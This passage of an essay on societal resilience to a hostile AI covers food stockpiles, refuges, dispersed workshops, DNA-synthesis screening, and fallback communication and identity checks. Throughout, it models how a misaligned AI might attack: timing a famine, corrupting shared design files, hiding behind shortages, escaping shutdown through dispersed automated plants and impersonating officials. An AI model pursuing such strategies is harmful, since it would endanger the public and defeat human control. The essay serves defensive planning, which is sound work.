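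Mushrooms now look like a weak part of that plan. Richards (2025) calculated in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* that feeding the United States on oyster mushrooms would take roughly 10 to 20 times the wood the country harvests each year. Turning wood into sugar is far more efficient. If converted, existing ethanol plants, breweries and paper mills could supply about half of the country's calories that way, though people can't live on sugar alone.

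Richards studied the extreme case in which every crop dies at once and nobody can grow more outdoors. This is close to the threat that mirror bacteria might pose to plants. He prefers to replace the crops with bacteria that live on natural gas. Companies already make these bacteria as animal feed. Feeding the United States this way would take about 16% of its natural gas, 6% of its electricity and more than 700 factories costing about $530 billion.

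Food could run out before these factories open. US food stocks are lowest in September, just before the main harvest, when they would last about 22 months on a ration of 2,100 calories a day. At a normal pace, the first factory of this kind would take almost 50 months to build and start. Richards estimates that an emergency programme could reduce this to 28.8 months, or 22.4 if engineers had already built one like it. Making the food last 28.8 months would mean cutting the ration to about 1,600 calories a day. Volunteers in a wartime experiment in Minnesota lost about a quarter of their weight in six months on roughly that amount. Factories that opened early would ease the shortage, and having one working plant before the disaster would shorten emergency construction by more than six months.

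Stocks are highest in December, when they would last almost 70 months, so an AI that could choose the date would attack in September. It could also attack the factories. Richards assumes that only farming fails and that gas, power and steel remain available. His result is good evidence that a rich country could survive a plant disease, but hardly any evidence about an attacker that also cuts off the gas, which the factories need to feed the bacteria.

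### What governments keep

In an ordinary disaster, help comes from unaffected areas. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), an essay by the retired US Army officer George Franco, warns that an AI-enabled attack might strike many regions at once and leave no one free to help. Franco calls for local stocks of food, water, fuel and medicine, and points to Sweden and Taiwan as examples.

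Finland has one of the most thorough stockpiling systems. In 2018 its government set a target of stocking enough imported fuel for five months of normal use and enough grain for at least six. The National Emergency Supply Agency manages the reserves, and a levy on energy pays for them. Finnish law also requires drug manufacturers and importers to hold three, six or ten months' supply of important medicines, depending on the type. Five months of fuel would outlast the three months of isolation that Australia asks its utilities to prepare for, but not the two years or more it can take to get a new large transformer.

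Sweden dismantled most of its national stockpiles after the Cold War and has begun to rebuild them. It asks each household to be able to support itself for a week. The European Commission's preparedness strategy of March 2025 encourages people across the EU to keep enough supplies for at least 72 hours. Three days of food is too little to outlast a siege, but it gives officials time to organise rationing before people go hungry. The food is also spread over about 200 million homes, so it is almost impossible to destroy.

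Companies that hold reserves usually rotate them through ordinary trade, so that the oldest medicine leaves first and little of it expires. But the reserve then depends on the company's computers. In April 2021, ransomware hit Bakker Logistiek, a Dutch food distributor. Its warehouses still held goods, but staff could no longer tell where anything was, and Albert Heijn supermarkets ran short of cheese. A weekly paper list of what is on each shelf would protect a reserve against this quite cheaply.

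### Shelters and refuges

A shelter protects people for hours or months until conditions outside return to normal. A refuge is prepared so that a group can survive a catastrophe inside it, and its occupants may have to rebuild afterward without help. Swiss bunkers are mostly shelters. In 2011, they had room for the country's whole population, with food and basic fuel for four and a half months.

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will occur, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then contribute something to recovery that survivors outside could not. He argues that few catastrophes meet all three conditions. Hurricanes leave plenty of survivors elsewhere. A nearby supernova would damage the environment for longer than a refuge could last. Even in a terrible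 pandemic, the occupants would probably not be the only survivors, because submarine crews can stay underwater for more than 90 days and over 100 largely uncontacted peoples avoid outsiders.

Beckstead sees more promise for refuges in a famine or a social collapse. A refuge would add almost nothing to the world's food or population, but its occupants would have supplies, skills and a working organisation in one place, while other survivors might be scattered. He still suspects that money would do more good if spent on ordinary biosecurity, general stocks of food and skills, or tests of emergency food production.

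He groups runaway AI with alien invasion as a hostile force that "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". He makes this claim in a single sentence, and it is less obvious for an AI that has killed many people but doesn't yet control much machinery.

Whole countries can also be refuges. In 2020 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked 20 island nations by how well they could preserve a technological society through an extreme pandemic. Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand, with Iceland third. Such a refuge would have millions of inhabitants and its own farms and universities, which largely answers Beckstead's doubts about what a small group could rebuild. But islands depend on imports. New Zealand, for example, has imported all its refined fuel since its only oil refinery closed in 2022. Closing its ports also doesn't protect an island from an AI while its internet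 cables still work.

More recent proposals concentrate on engineered diseases. In 2022, for example, Ulrik Horn launched Fønix, a project to build shelters against biological weapons. The most ambitious designs seal off a permanent crew. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015), Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra had already named isolation and self-sufficiency as the qualities to aim for, and an underground site that never exchanges anything with the surface comes closest. Such a site can overheat, because a hundred people give off about 10 kilowatts, their lamps and machines give off much more, and rock carries heat away slowly. To remove the heat, Baum and colleagues suggest laying networks of pipes or building near flowing groundwater or in ice.

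A sealed refuge protects its crew only if they entered before the pathogen did. Suppose a disease spreads unnoticed for four months and crews change every six. When doctors detect it, there is a two-in-three chance that the current crew arrived after the release and may have brought it in. Two refuges that change crews three months apart reduce the chance that both are exposed to one in three. With three refuges, two months apart, at least one crew will always have entered before the release. The timetable fails if the disease can spread undetected for six months or more, and an attacker who knew the timetable would have a reason to design such a disease.

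### A danger that ends and an opponent that searches

Two simplified cases show what a refuge can do. In the first, a pathogen kills almost everyone and then dies out because it has no hosts left. A hundred people leave their refuge after two years and find houses, tools, seeds and libraries intact. At 2% growth a year, they would still need about 465 years to reach a million people, but no adversary would be trying to stop them, and they would become safer each year.

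If the opponent survives, remembers where the refuge is or might be, and keeps looking, secrecy protects the refuge only temporarily. The US government hid a bunker for Congress under a resort in West Virginia for about thirty years, until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s. An AI could search old planning files, invoices and satellite images much faster than a journalist.

The table compares the two cases. In the first, a refuge has a 5% chance of being lost in its first year, and that risk halves each year after. In the second, the risk stays at 5% a year. The last column assumes ten refuges that the opponent has to find separately.

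| Years | Danger that fades, one refuge survives | Opponent that searches, one refuge survives | Opponent that searches, at least one of ten survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 90% | 8% | 55% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.6% | 6% |

Building more refuges considerably delays their discovery but doesn't prevent it, and the extra sites don't help if a single document lists them all. A refuge that moves is harder to find from old records. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) proposes converted nuclear submarines, which could supply energy, oxygen and fresh water for years. But submarines eventually have to return to port for repairs, and ports are easy to watch.

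Survival leads to recovery if the danger ends before the supplies do and the survivors are free to grow afterwards. If an AI is searching for them, hiding usually only postpones defeat. The AI might leave them alive because killing them isn't worth the effort, but they would have no more control over the future than if they had surrendered. Gruetzemacher reasonably judges a recovery partly by whether humanity keeps its strategic options, and people who have to hide for a century would have very few.

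If an AI's pathogen killed the workers who keep its computers running, the AI would shut down too, and survivors in refuges would outlast it. They would have to avoid restarting any computer that still held the AI. A careful AI would wait to attack until robots could do the workers' jobs, so refuges offer the most protection against an impatient or clumsy attacker.

The other exception is a refuge that gives people who are still fighting more time. If a shutdown takes three weeks, a bunker that keeps the responsible officials and engineers alive for a month may decide the outcome. The bunker needs a way to send orders more than it needs a balanced population or a seed bank. Governments could adapt their existing command bunkers, which would cost far less than building a home for humanity's last hundred people.

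### Depots as targets

Food reserves make a country harder to starve, because an attacker has to keep production down for longer than the reserves last, while repair crews work and emergency food production grows. This removes much of the leverage of an AI trying to win by famine, except where it can attack farms, factories and reserves together. Refuges do very little to reduce an AI's leverage, because it doesn't need to kill the last hundred people to win.

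Large depots can also give an attacker leverage again. If a country keeps 90 days of fuel in five depots and an attacker destroys four, it has 18 days left. If the same fuel is in 500 tanks, losing four removes less than a day's supply. Small tanks are more expensive to guard and refill, so it might be sensible to keep a few weeks' supply in them close to users and the rest in large depots. The Finnish agency keeps the locations of its emergency stores secret, though delivery records may reveal them.

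Threats work on a shorter timescale than famine, so a government with five months of fuel can refuse a demand that expires in a week, at least until the attacker shows it can reach the depots. Reserves also make it easier to order a shutdown. A private refuge might have a worse effect on leaders, because those who were sure of surviving could take greater risks with everyone else's lives.

An AI could cause confusion by falsely claiming to have poisoned one of the food depots. Officials would then have to choose between testing every depot while people queue outside and handing out food that many would be afraid to eat. Households with a week's food at home could wait for the test results.

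## Local manufacturing as a reserve and as a danger

As long as it has power and materials, a workshop can keep making whatever people turn out to need, whereas a stockpile runs out and contains only what someone thought to buy. In distributed manufacturing, many small sites make goods from shared designs. *Tessellated Biomes* (2026), a paper on robotic building, describes this as local production with digital coordination. The best-known machine for it is the 3D printer, which builds an object layer by layer from a computer file, but an ordinary machine shop with a computer-controlled lathe can also make goods from shared designs.

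A factory that uses its spare capacity to add a night shift makes more of the same product in the same place, so an attacker who destroys the factory destroys the spare capacity too. Local workshops are slower than a stockpile and usually more expensive than a factory, but an attacker has no single plant to destroy. Workshops can also make a repair part near the broken machine and change products quickly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Belgian company Materialise took four hours to design an attachment that lets people open doors with a forearm, according to *Industrial applications of 3D printing* (Abbas, 2021).

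### Swabs, face shields and ventilators in 2020

Nasal swabs were the clearest success of local manufacturing during the pandemic. Conventional production had been concentrated in Italy, and hospitals everywhere ran short at once. Abbas reports that one print run could make 300 swabs in 3 hours and 40 minutes, at about $0.25 each. At six runs a day, 56 printers could make 100,000 swabs daily. The printer manufacturer Formlabs reached that output at its peak, according to *The Unprecedented Role of 3D Printing Technology in Fighting the COVID-19 Pandemic*. *A 3D-printed nasopharyngeal swab for COVID-19 diagnostic testing* describes one design that spread to at least seven US states and ten other countries, with more than a million swabs in Ohio alone.

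Swabs are easy to print because they are small and have no moving parts, and hospitals could test them properly. *Open Development and Clinical Validation of Multiple 3D-Printed Nasopharyngeal Collection Swabs* describes how health workers, manufacturers and scientists developed and clinically validated several designs for mass production. When one company makes 100,000 swabs a day, it has mostly shown that it can change products quickly, and has done little to disperse production.

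Printed face shields cost between $10 and $177 each, depending on materials and durability. Suppose a mould costs $20,000 and takes four weeks to make, after which each shield costs $1. Moulded shields are then cheaper than $10 printed ones for any order above about 2,200, but hospitals with printers can make shields during the four weeks. Printing is therefore most useful until a factory can take over, or for parts that only a few people need.

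Ventilator splitters, printed connectors that let several patients share one machine, were much less successful. Abbas reports that one ventilator could supply four simulated adults for a limited time. But real patients' lungs differ, and the patient with the stiffest lungs gets too little air. In March 2020 several American medical societies advised against sharing ventilators because doctors could not do it safely with the equipment they had.

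Quality problems affected simpler products too. *Low-tech solutions for the COVID19 supply chain crisis* (2020) warned that many shared designs did not include enough instructions to make and use them properly. In response, the US National Institutes of Health, the Food and Drug Administration and others set up a collection of reviewed designs. In the weeks before such a review exists, an attacker could publish a plausible design that fails in use.

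Companies without printers also adapted, switching to hand sanitiser, masks and gowns. Pachot, Albouy-Kissi and colleagues (2022), in *Decision support system for distributed manufacturing based on input-output analysis*, argue that a company can make such a switch when the new product needs similar know-how to the old one. They estimate this similarity from which products countries tend to export together, and use the estimates to suggest local suppliers. Officials could list likely switches before a crisis and print the list.

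### Ukraine's dispersed factories

Ukraine has expanded its drone production even though Russia attacks its workshops, a threat that workshops did not face during the pandemic. The country had seven drone manufacturers in 2022 and more than 500 in 2024, according to the Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a Ukrainian study of the industry's suppliers. The Australian Army Research Centre puts production at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million in 2025. Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026) gives only a few hundred for 2022 but forecasts about 7 million for 2026.

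Much of this growth began in home workshops. *Game of drones* (2025), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW, says they reduced the risk that airstrikes would destroy production. Ukraine also spread artillery shell production over several sites for the same reason, according to European Security & Defence's *Ukraine's industry after four years of full-scale war* (2026). A large site is a much easier target. Russian strikes shut a German-owned wiring plant in the Zhytomyr region and put 3,600 jobs at risk, according to Mukhina's *Russian strikes close plant of Ukraine’s biggest aid backer* (2026).

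Dispersal made training and repair harder, because Ukraine's drone forces were using more than 250 models built in different ways and to uneven standards. In December 2024 the government began requiring quality certificates, but OSW found that this slowed purchasing and created opportunities for corruption. By November 2026, manufacturers were also struggling to find workers, money and landlords willing to risk their buildings being targeted. Several had moved their headquarters or production to places such as Estonia, Texas and Oregon.

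A concentrated industry can also survive a war if its owner can defend it. Russia makes attack drones in a special economic zone deep inside the country, and *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the site kept growing. Ukraine's record is good evidence that dispersal keeps production going under missile attack, but it doesn't show that dispersal is always better.

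Ukraine's experience is weaker evidence about a misaligned AI. Russia has to find each workshop and send a missile or drone to it, but an AI that attacks over a network might reach all 500 companies through a shared design program or ordering system. In June 2025 Ukraine launched a digital platform that lets brigades order drones directly from selected suppliers. The platform speeds up deliveries, but an attacker who disabled it would interrupt orders to many factories without attacking the factories themselves.

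### From a pump controller back to its suppliers

Suppose an attack destroys the controllers at a town's waterworks. A local workshop can print new cases, and a small electronics company can solder parts onto circuit boards. But neither can make the processor, and the number of finished controllers depends on the scarcest part:

controllers = the smallest value of (parts in stock ÷ parts needed per controller)

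With 500 cases, 300 circuit boards and 40 processors, the town gets 40 controllers. More printers wouldn't change that.

Ukraine's drone makers faced the same limit. About 95% of the drones supplied to the military in 2024 came from Ukrainian assembly lines, but in the first five months of that year 88.9% of imported drone components, by value, came from China. The Snake Island Institute found that Ukraine made none of the tiny components that manufacturers solder onto circuit boards, had limited capacity to make the boards, and produced no motor magnets on an industrial scale. When China tightened its export rules, some components tripled in price. China's share fell to about 38% by the first half of 2025, but 29 of 30 manufacturers surveyed still imported parts from there.

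An attacker with money can also buy the factory that makes a bottleneck component. Oleksandr Yakovenko, the founder of TAF Drones, was negotiating to buy the whole output of a Chinese factory, about 100,000 motors a month, when Russian buyers bought the factory itself.

The industry had grown to more than 900 companies by the time of a later study by Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues. They found that Ukrainian suppliers have a smaller share of the market for more complex components. Local suppliers offer plenty of frames and antennas but far fewer motors, optics and electronics. The estimates rely on manufacturers' own reports, but the pattern is expected, since frames can be made with a cutting machine, while making chips requires one of the most expensive factories in the world.

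Materials can be bottlenecks too. In July 1993 an explosion closed a Japanese plant that made roughly 60% of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used to seal chips, and memory prices jumped. The pump needs bearings, and the machines that grind bearings accurately need precise bearings themselves. These machines come mainly from specialist firms in a few countries, including Japan, Germany and Switzerland.

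Germany lost much of its bearing production in 1943, when American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, which made about half of its bearings. The Americans suffered heavy losses and stayed away for four months. Germany used the time to spread production across other sites while factories drew on existing stocks. The American survey of the bombing found no measurable effect on essential war production. Dispersal worked because stocks covered the shortfall and the attacker paused. An AI attacker might not pause, since it would have no aircrews to lose.

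The cheapest remedy is to store the parts that nobody nearby can make. If a processor costs $10, 10,000 of them cost $100,000 and fit in a cupboard, and they could go into controllers for pumps, boilers or generators as needed. Utilities would also need software that runs without the manufacturer's online licence check. Better still, engineers can design replacements that need fewer imported parts. For example, a float switch and a relay can keep the water in a tank between two levels without a chip, although they can't report a fault to a distant control room.

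### The case that local machines help the attacker

The flexibility that makes these machines useful in a disaster can also help an attacker. The argument has three premises:

1. Machines that make many useful things can also make harmful ones.
2. Many small sites are harder to watch than a few large ones.
3. An AI without a body needs somebody's machines to act in the physical world.

If all three are true, then every additional workshop gives a misaligned AI another chance to do physical harm.

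Printed firearms show that general-purpose machines can make harmful items. *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026) reports that US police recovered and submitted about 1,600 privately made guns to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. Those figures include guns assembled from kits, so they don't show how many were printed. The upward trend isn't inevitable. In California, the number of untraceable guns recovered from crimes fell by 17% in 2025, to 37% below its 2021 level, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026).

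Small sites are hard to monitor mainly because there are so many of them. Inspectors who make 1,000 visits a year can visit each of 20 factories fifty times a year, but each of 5,000 workshops only once every five years. An attacker may also need only one site to fail. If an AI has an independent 1% chance of tricking any given site into making something dangerous, its chance of succeeding at least once is 18% with 20 sites and 99% with 500. But a workshop makes far less than a factory, so this matters most when a very small quantity can do great harm.

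An AI would need machines, but it could already use existing ones. Many commercial workshops accept a design file and payment online and post the finished part to the customer. Lieb quotes an industry estimate of more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide. Adding 10,000 for emergency workshops would increase that by about 0.3%, which would hardly change an attacker's options. New capacity would matter more if it involved machines that are still rare, or sites where robots do the assembly and no worker can ask what a product is for.

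Dispersal can also protect an escaped AI. Gruetzemacher's case for containment relies on people being able to cut the AI off from factories, robots and electricity. People can close five plants in a day, but if there are 2,000 small automated plants, each with its own power and local stocks, closing 99% of them leaves 20 running.

### Printers that refuse and DNA machines that ask permission

In May 2026, New York passed a law that will require 3D printers to compare each design with a library of firearm parts and refuse to print close matches. The requirement starts in 2029 at the earliest, and later if experts decide that it isn't yet feasible. California enacted a similar law in the autumn. It exempts existing printers, and its main requirement can't start until the standards body ASTM acts (Udinmwen, 2026, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*).

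*California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) argues that reliable detection is impossible because harmless parts and weapon parts often have the same geometry. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops such technology, replies that geometric search is mature and ready for the task. Even a good detector would block many harmless parts. If one job in 10,000 is a gun part, a detector that catches 95% of gun parts and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else would block 95 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless ones in a million jobs. After an attack, some of those harmless parts could be urgently needed for repairs. An AI that got into the update service for the blocking software could also stop every printer that uses it from making a pump part, which would turn a safety measure into a common-cause failure.

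DNA synthesis is a better candidate for control because the machines are rarer and more specialised. A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a company that might check the request. A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*. An institution that violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years.

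The policy applies only to recipients of federal money for life sciences research, and it doesn't take full effect until October 2027. In the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warns that the rules cover only new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to take back older ones but doesn't require it. A bill before Congress, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would extend duties to anyone who sells synthesisers in the United States, whoever the buyer is. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that such conditions could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

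Both sets of rules came after the machines were in use. That is a reason to build controls into new kinds of local factory before governments pay to install thousands of them. These controls could conflict somewhat with isolation, because a synthesiser that needs a distant screener's permission may stop working when the network fails. Laboratories that develop tests and vaccines would need their own offline screener, with people who can vouch for it.

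### One file, a thousand faulty parts

Shared designs let a workshop in one country use the work of engineers in another, but an attacker who corrupts a shared design can spoil the output of every workshop that uses it. In 2016, researchers altered the design file of a drone propeller so that the printed part looked normal but broke in flight. If an AI weakened the design of a pump part in the same way, hundreds of towns might install the part before the first one failed.

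*Potential applications of Distributed Ledger Technology to the Defence Support Network* (2018) identifies malicious changes to design files as a risk of printing military spare parts near the front. It discusses encrypting the files and keeping them in a shared record that nobody can alter unnoticed. Digital signatures are simpler than a shared record. The designer signs the approved file, and the workshop's machine rejects any copy with even one changed dimension.

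A signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it. It gives no protection if the AI changed the design beforehand, stole the signing key or took over the printer. Workshops therefore need to test what they make, for example by breaking one part from every batch on a simple rig that isn't connected to a network. For the most important parts, two teams could produce different designs. Workshops should also keep local copies of the signed files in case they can't reach the server.

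### Which machines to spread

The balance depends on how common a machine already is and how much harm a small output can do.

| Machines | Gain for defenders | Gain for a misaligned AI | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic printers, ordinary machine tools | Repair parts, simple medical goods | Small, because millions exist | Spread widely, with signed designs |
| Circuit-board assembly | Controllers and radios | Moderate, because it could hide flaws in vital equipment | Spread, with tests on separate equipment |
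| Factories run largely by robots | High output when workers are ill | Large, because it needs fewer human helpers | Few sites, with staff who can cut the power |
| DNA synthesisers | Faster tests and vaccines | Large, because a small quantity may be enough | Licences and screening for every buyer |

Limiting machines by type is more dependable than trying to recognise every harmful design. A workshop that has only a plastic printer and a lathe can't make DNA, whatever file it receives. Licences also burden legitimate users less if they cover only a few risky processes and exempt ordinary repair work.

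Spreading manufacturing across many small workshops helps defenders more than a misaligned AI if the AI still depends on people to handle physical goods and the workshops can run offline with scarce parts already in stock. The advantage shifts toward the AI as robots improve. An AI that controls enough robots could use small factories to repair itself and expand, in which case a country might be safer with a few large plants that people can guard and shut down.

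### Effects on each form of leverage

Local workshops reduce the leverage of an attacker who relies on destruction, but mainly over weeks and months. They can keep waterworks and ambulances running after an attack on a distant factory, but can't replace a large transformer or a chip plant. An attacker who can hit the few suppliers of chips and bearings still has most of that leverage once local stocks run out.

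Whether local manufacturing weakens a threat depends on what the attacker threatens to do. If an AI threatens to destroy the only factory that makes a valve, a government can refuse its demands more easily once three workshops have made and tested that valve. A demonstration with ordinary parts, before any crisis, would be cheap and convincing. Such a demonstration wouldn't help against a threat to release a pathogen, and careless expansion of DNA synthesis could make that threat more believable.

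Workshops give almost no protection against an AI that uses disorder as cover, and emergency production could even add to that cover. Officials are most likely to waive checks on designs and customers when hospitals are short of equipment, so an AI that needs someone to make a suspicious part has a reason to cause a shortage first. Governments can decide in advance which checks they may relax, such as paperwork for face shields, and which they must keep, such as DNA screening.

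## Communication and proof of identity after networks are compromised

Most fallback measures depend on somebody giving an order. A substation crew needs to hear which switch to close, pharmacies need to know when to start rationing, and an official has to tell a data centre to cut its power. An attacker inside the telephone network could block such an order, change it or send a false one.

Communication can fail in three ways, and each needs its own remedy. If someone jams a radio, the channel has failed. If a control room sends "close breaker 7" and the crew reads "close breaker 1", the channel works but the message has changed on the way. If the crew takes a clear, unaltered call from a perfect imitation of its supervisor, the only problem is the sender's identity, which a better radio won't fix. Secrecy often matters less, since an order to shut down a data centre works even if everyone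 hears it.

### Channels outside the compromised network

An out-of-band channel is a means of communication that doesn't depend on the network thought to be compromised. A second app on the same phone doesn't qualify, because both apps run on the same operating system and an intruder who controls the phone can read a message on the screen before either app encrypts it. Both apps usually need the same carrier too, and the new one may verify its user by sending a text to the same number. A second phone helps only if it uses a different carrier and different accounts. Staff can find shared dependencies by listing everything each channel needs. At Maersk, such a list would have shown that the internet phones ran on the network that NotPetya later destroyed.

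Telephone networks may also be compromised. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a China-linked group separate from Volt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies. It stole call records, listened in on some people in politics and government, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. CISA then advised likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted apps, which keep the carrier from reading messages. An intruder in the carrier's network could still cut the connection, and records of who calls whom would help an impostor choose whose voice to imitate. A satellite phone call also depends on the carrier if the other person answers on an ordinary mobile.

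| Channel | Range | Capacity | Power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency radio | Hundreds to thousands of kilometres | One conversation or slow data | A car battery can run a small station | Anyone can listen, and a strong transmitter can jam it |
| Dedicated line | As far as the cable runs | Very high on fibre | Both ends, plus amplifiers on long routes | Someone can cut it |
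| Satellite | Almost worldwide | Short texts to broadband | A battery for the terminal, much more for ground stations | Many users share one control system |
| Courier | A day's drive or flight | Almost unlimited | Fuel | Hours of delay |
| Meeting in person | One room | Speech and documents | None | People have to travel |

High-frequency (HF) radio reaches long distances because the upper atmosphere reflects its signals back to the ground, but it is slow. At 300 bits a second, a 2,000-character message takes about 53 seconds, so one station could send about 1,600 a day. That is plenty for orders but far too little for the data a modern control room uses. Solar storms can also black out HF radio for hours.

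A courier who drives six hours with a full 32 GB memory card moves data at an average of 12 megabits a second, about 40,000 times faster than that radio link. But none of the data arrives until the end of the drive, so couriers are better for delivering code lists and software than for running a power grid.

Operators run satellite links through ordinary computer networks on the ground, so the links can fail when those networks are compromised. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers got into the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT service and disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe without harming the satellite itself. A leased dedicated line often passes through the carrier's equipment, so it may not be fully separate either.

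The United States has an official HF radio scheme called SHARES (Shared Resources). CISA's *SHARES FAQs* describes it as a voluntary network of radio stations that belong to government, industry and disaster-response organisations. CISA's *SHARES Program Information* says these organisations mostly use radios they already own to send critical messages when landlines and mobile phones are down. The scheme also includes a nationwide HF email system, according to a former manager's biography, IWCE's *Ross Merlin, Government Relations Advisor, NVIS Communications*. Email needs computers that an intruder might reach, so voice is the safer fallback.

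SHARES is available around the clock, and nobody has to activate it. CISA's *Accessing SHARES* explains that the flag word "SHARES" is enough to get a message through. This is sensible in a hurricane, when delays can kill and few people would impersonate a hospital. But the word is public, so an AI with access to a transmitter could use it too, and members therefore need some other way to prove who they are.

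### Familiar voices and faces

People have long relied on a voice or a face as proof of identity. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were fake, and the employee sent about $25 million in 15 transfers.

Losses have grown since then. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the Italian private bank Fideuram lost nearly €100 million in a scam in which its chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. In November 2026, New York prosecutors announced charges against three people accused of stealing about $129 million. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes an alleged campaign that targeted thousands of companies, including hospital systems and a bank, for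 more than a year and a half. An employee would get an email from the "CEO" about a confidential deal, then a call in which AI imitated the CEO's voice and sometimes face. The fake CEO told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, whom the group also impersonated.

The second call is the most instructive part, because an employee who rang the lawyer would have felt that they were checking, even though the people they needed to check had supplied the contact. In *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, Brinsa points to a handwritten script with an answer for anyone who asked whether colleagues had signed the nondisclosure agreement. The answer was that the boss had expected the question and nobody else had signed yet. Prosecutors say an employee at a New York investment bank authorised a payment, but the back office stopped it. The group had sought about $2.85 million there.

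These crimes needed human callers and a lot of preparation. A misaligned AI could hold thousands of such conversations at once and might have read the target's correspondence first.

### Checking who gave an order

Calling back on a number from an old paper list would expose someone impersonating a lawyer. The callback is less reliable if the attacker controls the phone carrier and can redirect the call, so in that case the check should use a different channel.

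Challenge questions can verify identity without any equipment. In 2024, a Ferrari executive grew suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. An AI that had read Vigna's messages might have known the title. A good challenge question therefore has an answer that nobody has ever typed or said near a phone, and such answers are rarer than people think.

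A printed list of random codes is a better way for two control rooms to confirm each other's identity. Each room keeps a copy. One operator reads out a line number, the other replies with the code on that line, and both cross out that line. With four-digit codes, an impostor has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing correctly. Both sides should have a list of challenges, because answering a challenge does not verify the person who issued it. The list can also include a duress code, which sounds normal but means that someone is threatening the speaker.

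Engineers can check the equipment as well as the person. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020) describes GridState, a monitoring system used in the Plum Island restart exercises, where teams worked without their normal communications. When a circuit breaker received a remote command, GridState checked for voltage beyond the breaker and alerted an operator, who could ask the control room whether it had sent the command. If it hadn't, a technician could go to the substation and switch the breaker to local mode, in which most breakers ignore remote commands. The article's author is chief scientist of the association that developed GridState, so the praise for its accuracy deserves some caution, though the procedure is sound regardless of who makes the sensor.

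### When the encryption itself may fail

Secure websites and messaging apps rely on public-key encryption, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key even if someone is eavesdropping. It works only if certain calculations are much harder to reverse than to perform, and no one has proved that they are.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them by mid-2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies are withholding their methods. Withholding them slows down criminals, but a misaligned AI as capable as those models could find the weaknesses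 itself.

An internal Anthropic model found a new way for a quantum computer to attack two of the replacement post-quantum standards, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, so it is not a threat at present.

AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) considers what would happen if every form of public-key encryption failed. Ordinary encryption with a shared key would probably still work, because there are countless ways to scramble data thoroughly and no single method is likely to break them all. People could also still prove who they were with digital signatures, although engineers would have to replace the many signatures that use the broken mathematics. But people could no longer start a private conversation with a stranger without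 help from an intermediary, who could read and forge their messages. The essay suggests splitting that role among five providers in different countries, so that three have to cooperate to construct a key.

Power engineers and emergency officials mostly deal with people they can meet, so they can exchange keys in person before a crisis without needing an intermediary.

### One-time pads

A one-time pad is a list of random letters or numbers that two people share and use only once. To encrypt a word, the sender adds each pad letter to the matching letter of the message, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. With the pad letters QXMB, "HOLD" becomes "XLXE". Someone who intercepts XLXE can learn only the message's length, however much computing power or intelligence they have, because for every four-letter word there is a pad that would have produced it.

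However, a pad does not prevent an attacker from altering a message. If an AI guesses that the message is HOLD, it can change it to STOP without knowing the pad. It shifts the four encrypted letters forward by 11, 5, 3 and 12 places, turning XLXE into IQAQ, and the receiver subtracts the pad and reads STOP.

The remedy is to add a check number, calculated from further secret numbers on the pad. Suppose a code book assigns each order a number m below 999,983, which is a prime number. The sender takes two fresh random numbers a and b from the pad, and sends along with the order

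t = (a × m + b) mod 999,983

where "mod" means the remainder after division. For m = 4,120, a = 317 and b = 58,204, the check number is 364,261. The receiver repeats the calculation with a pocket calculator. An attacker who changes the order must also change t by a times the difference between the two orders, and one order with its check number reveals nothing about a. The attacker's best guess has a one in 999,983 chance of being right. Larger primes reduce that further, and the same method can protect longer messages.

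One-time pads used to be impractical because spies had to carry them on paper, but a memory card can now hold enough random data for text messages. A 32 GB card holds enough for 16 million messages of 2,000 characters, or 1,000 messages a day for over 40 years. It would also cover about a year of continuous compressed speech, but less than a day of good video.

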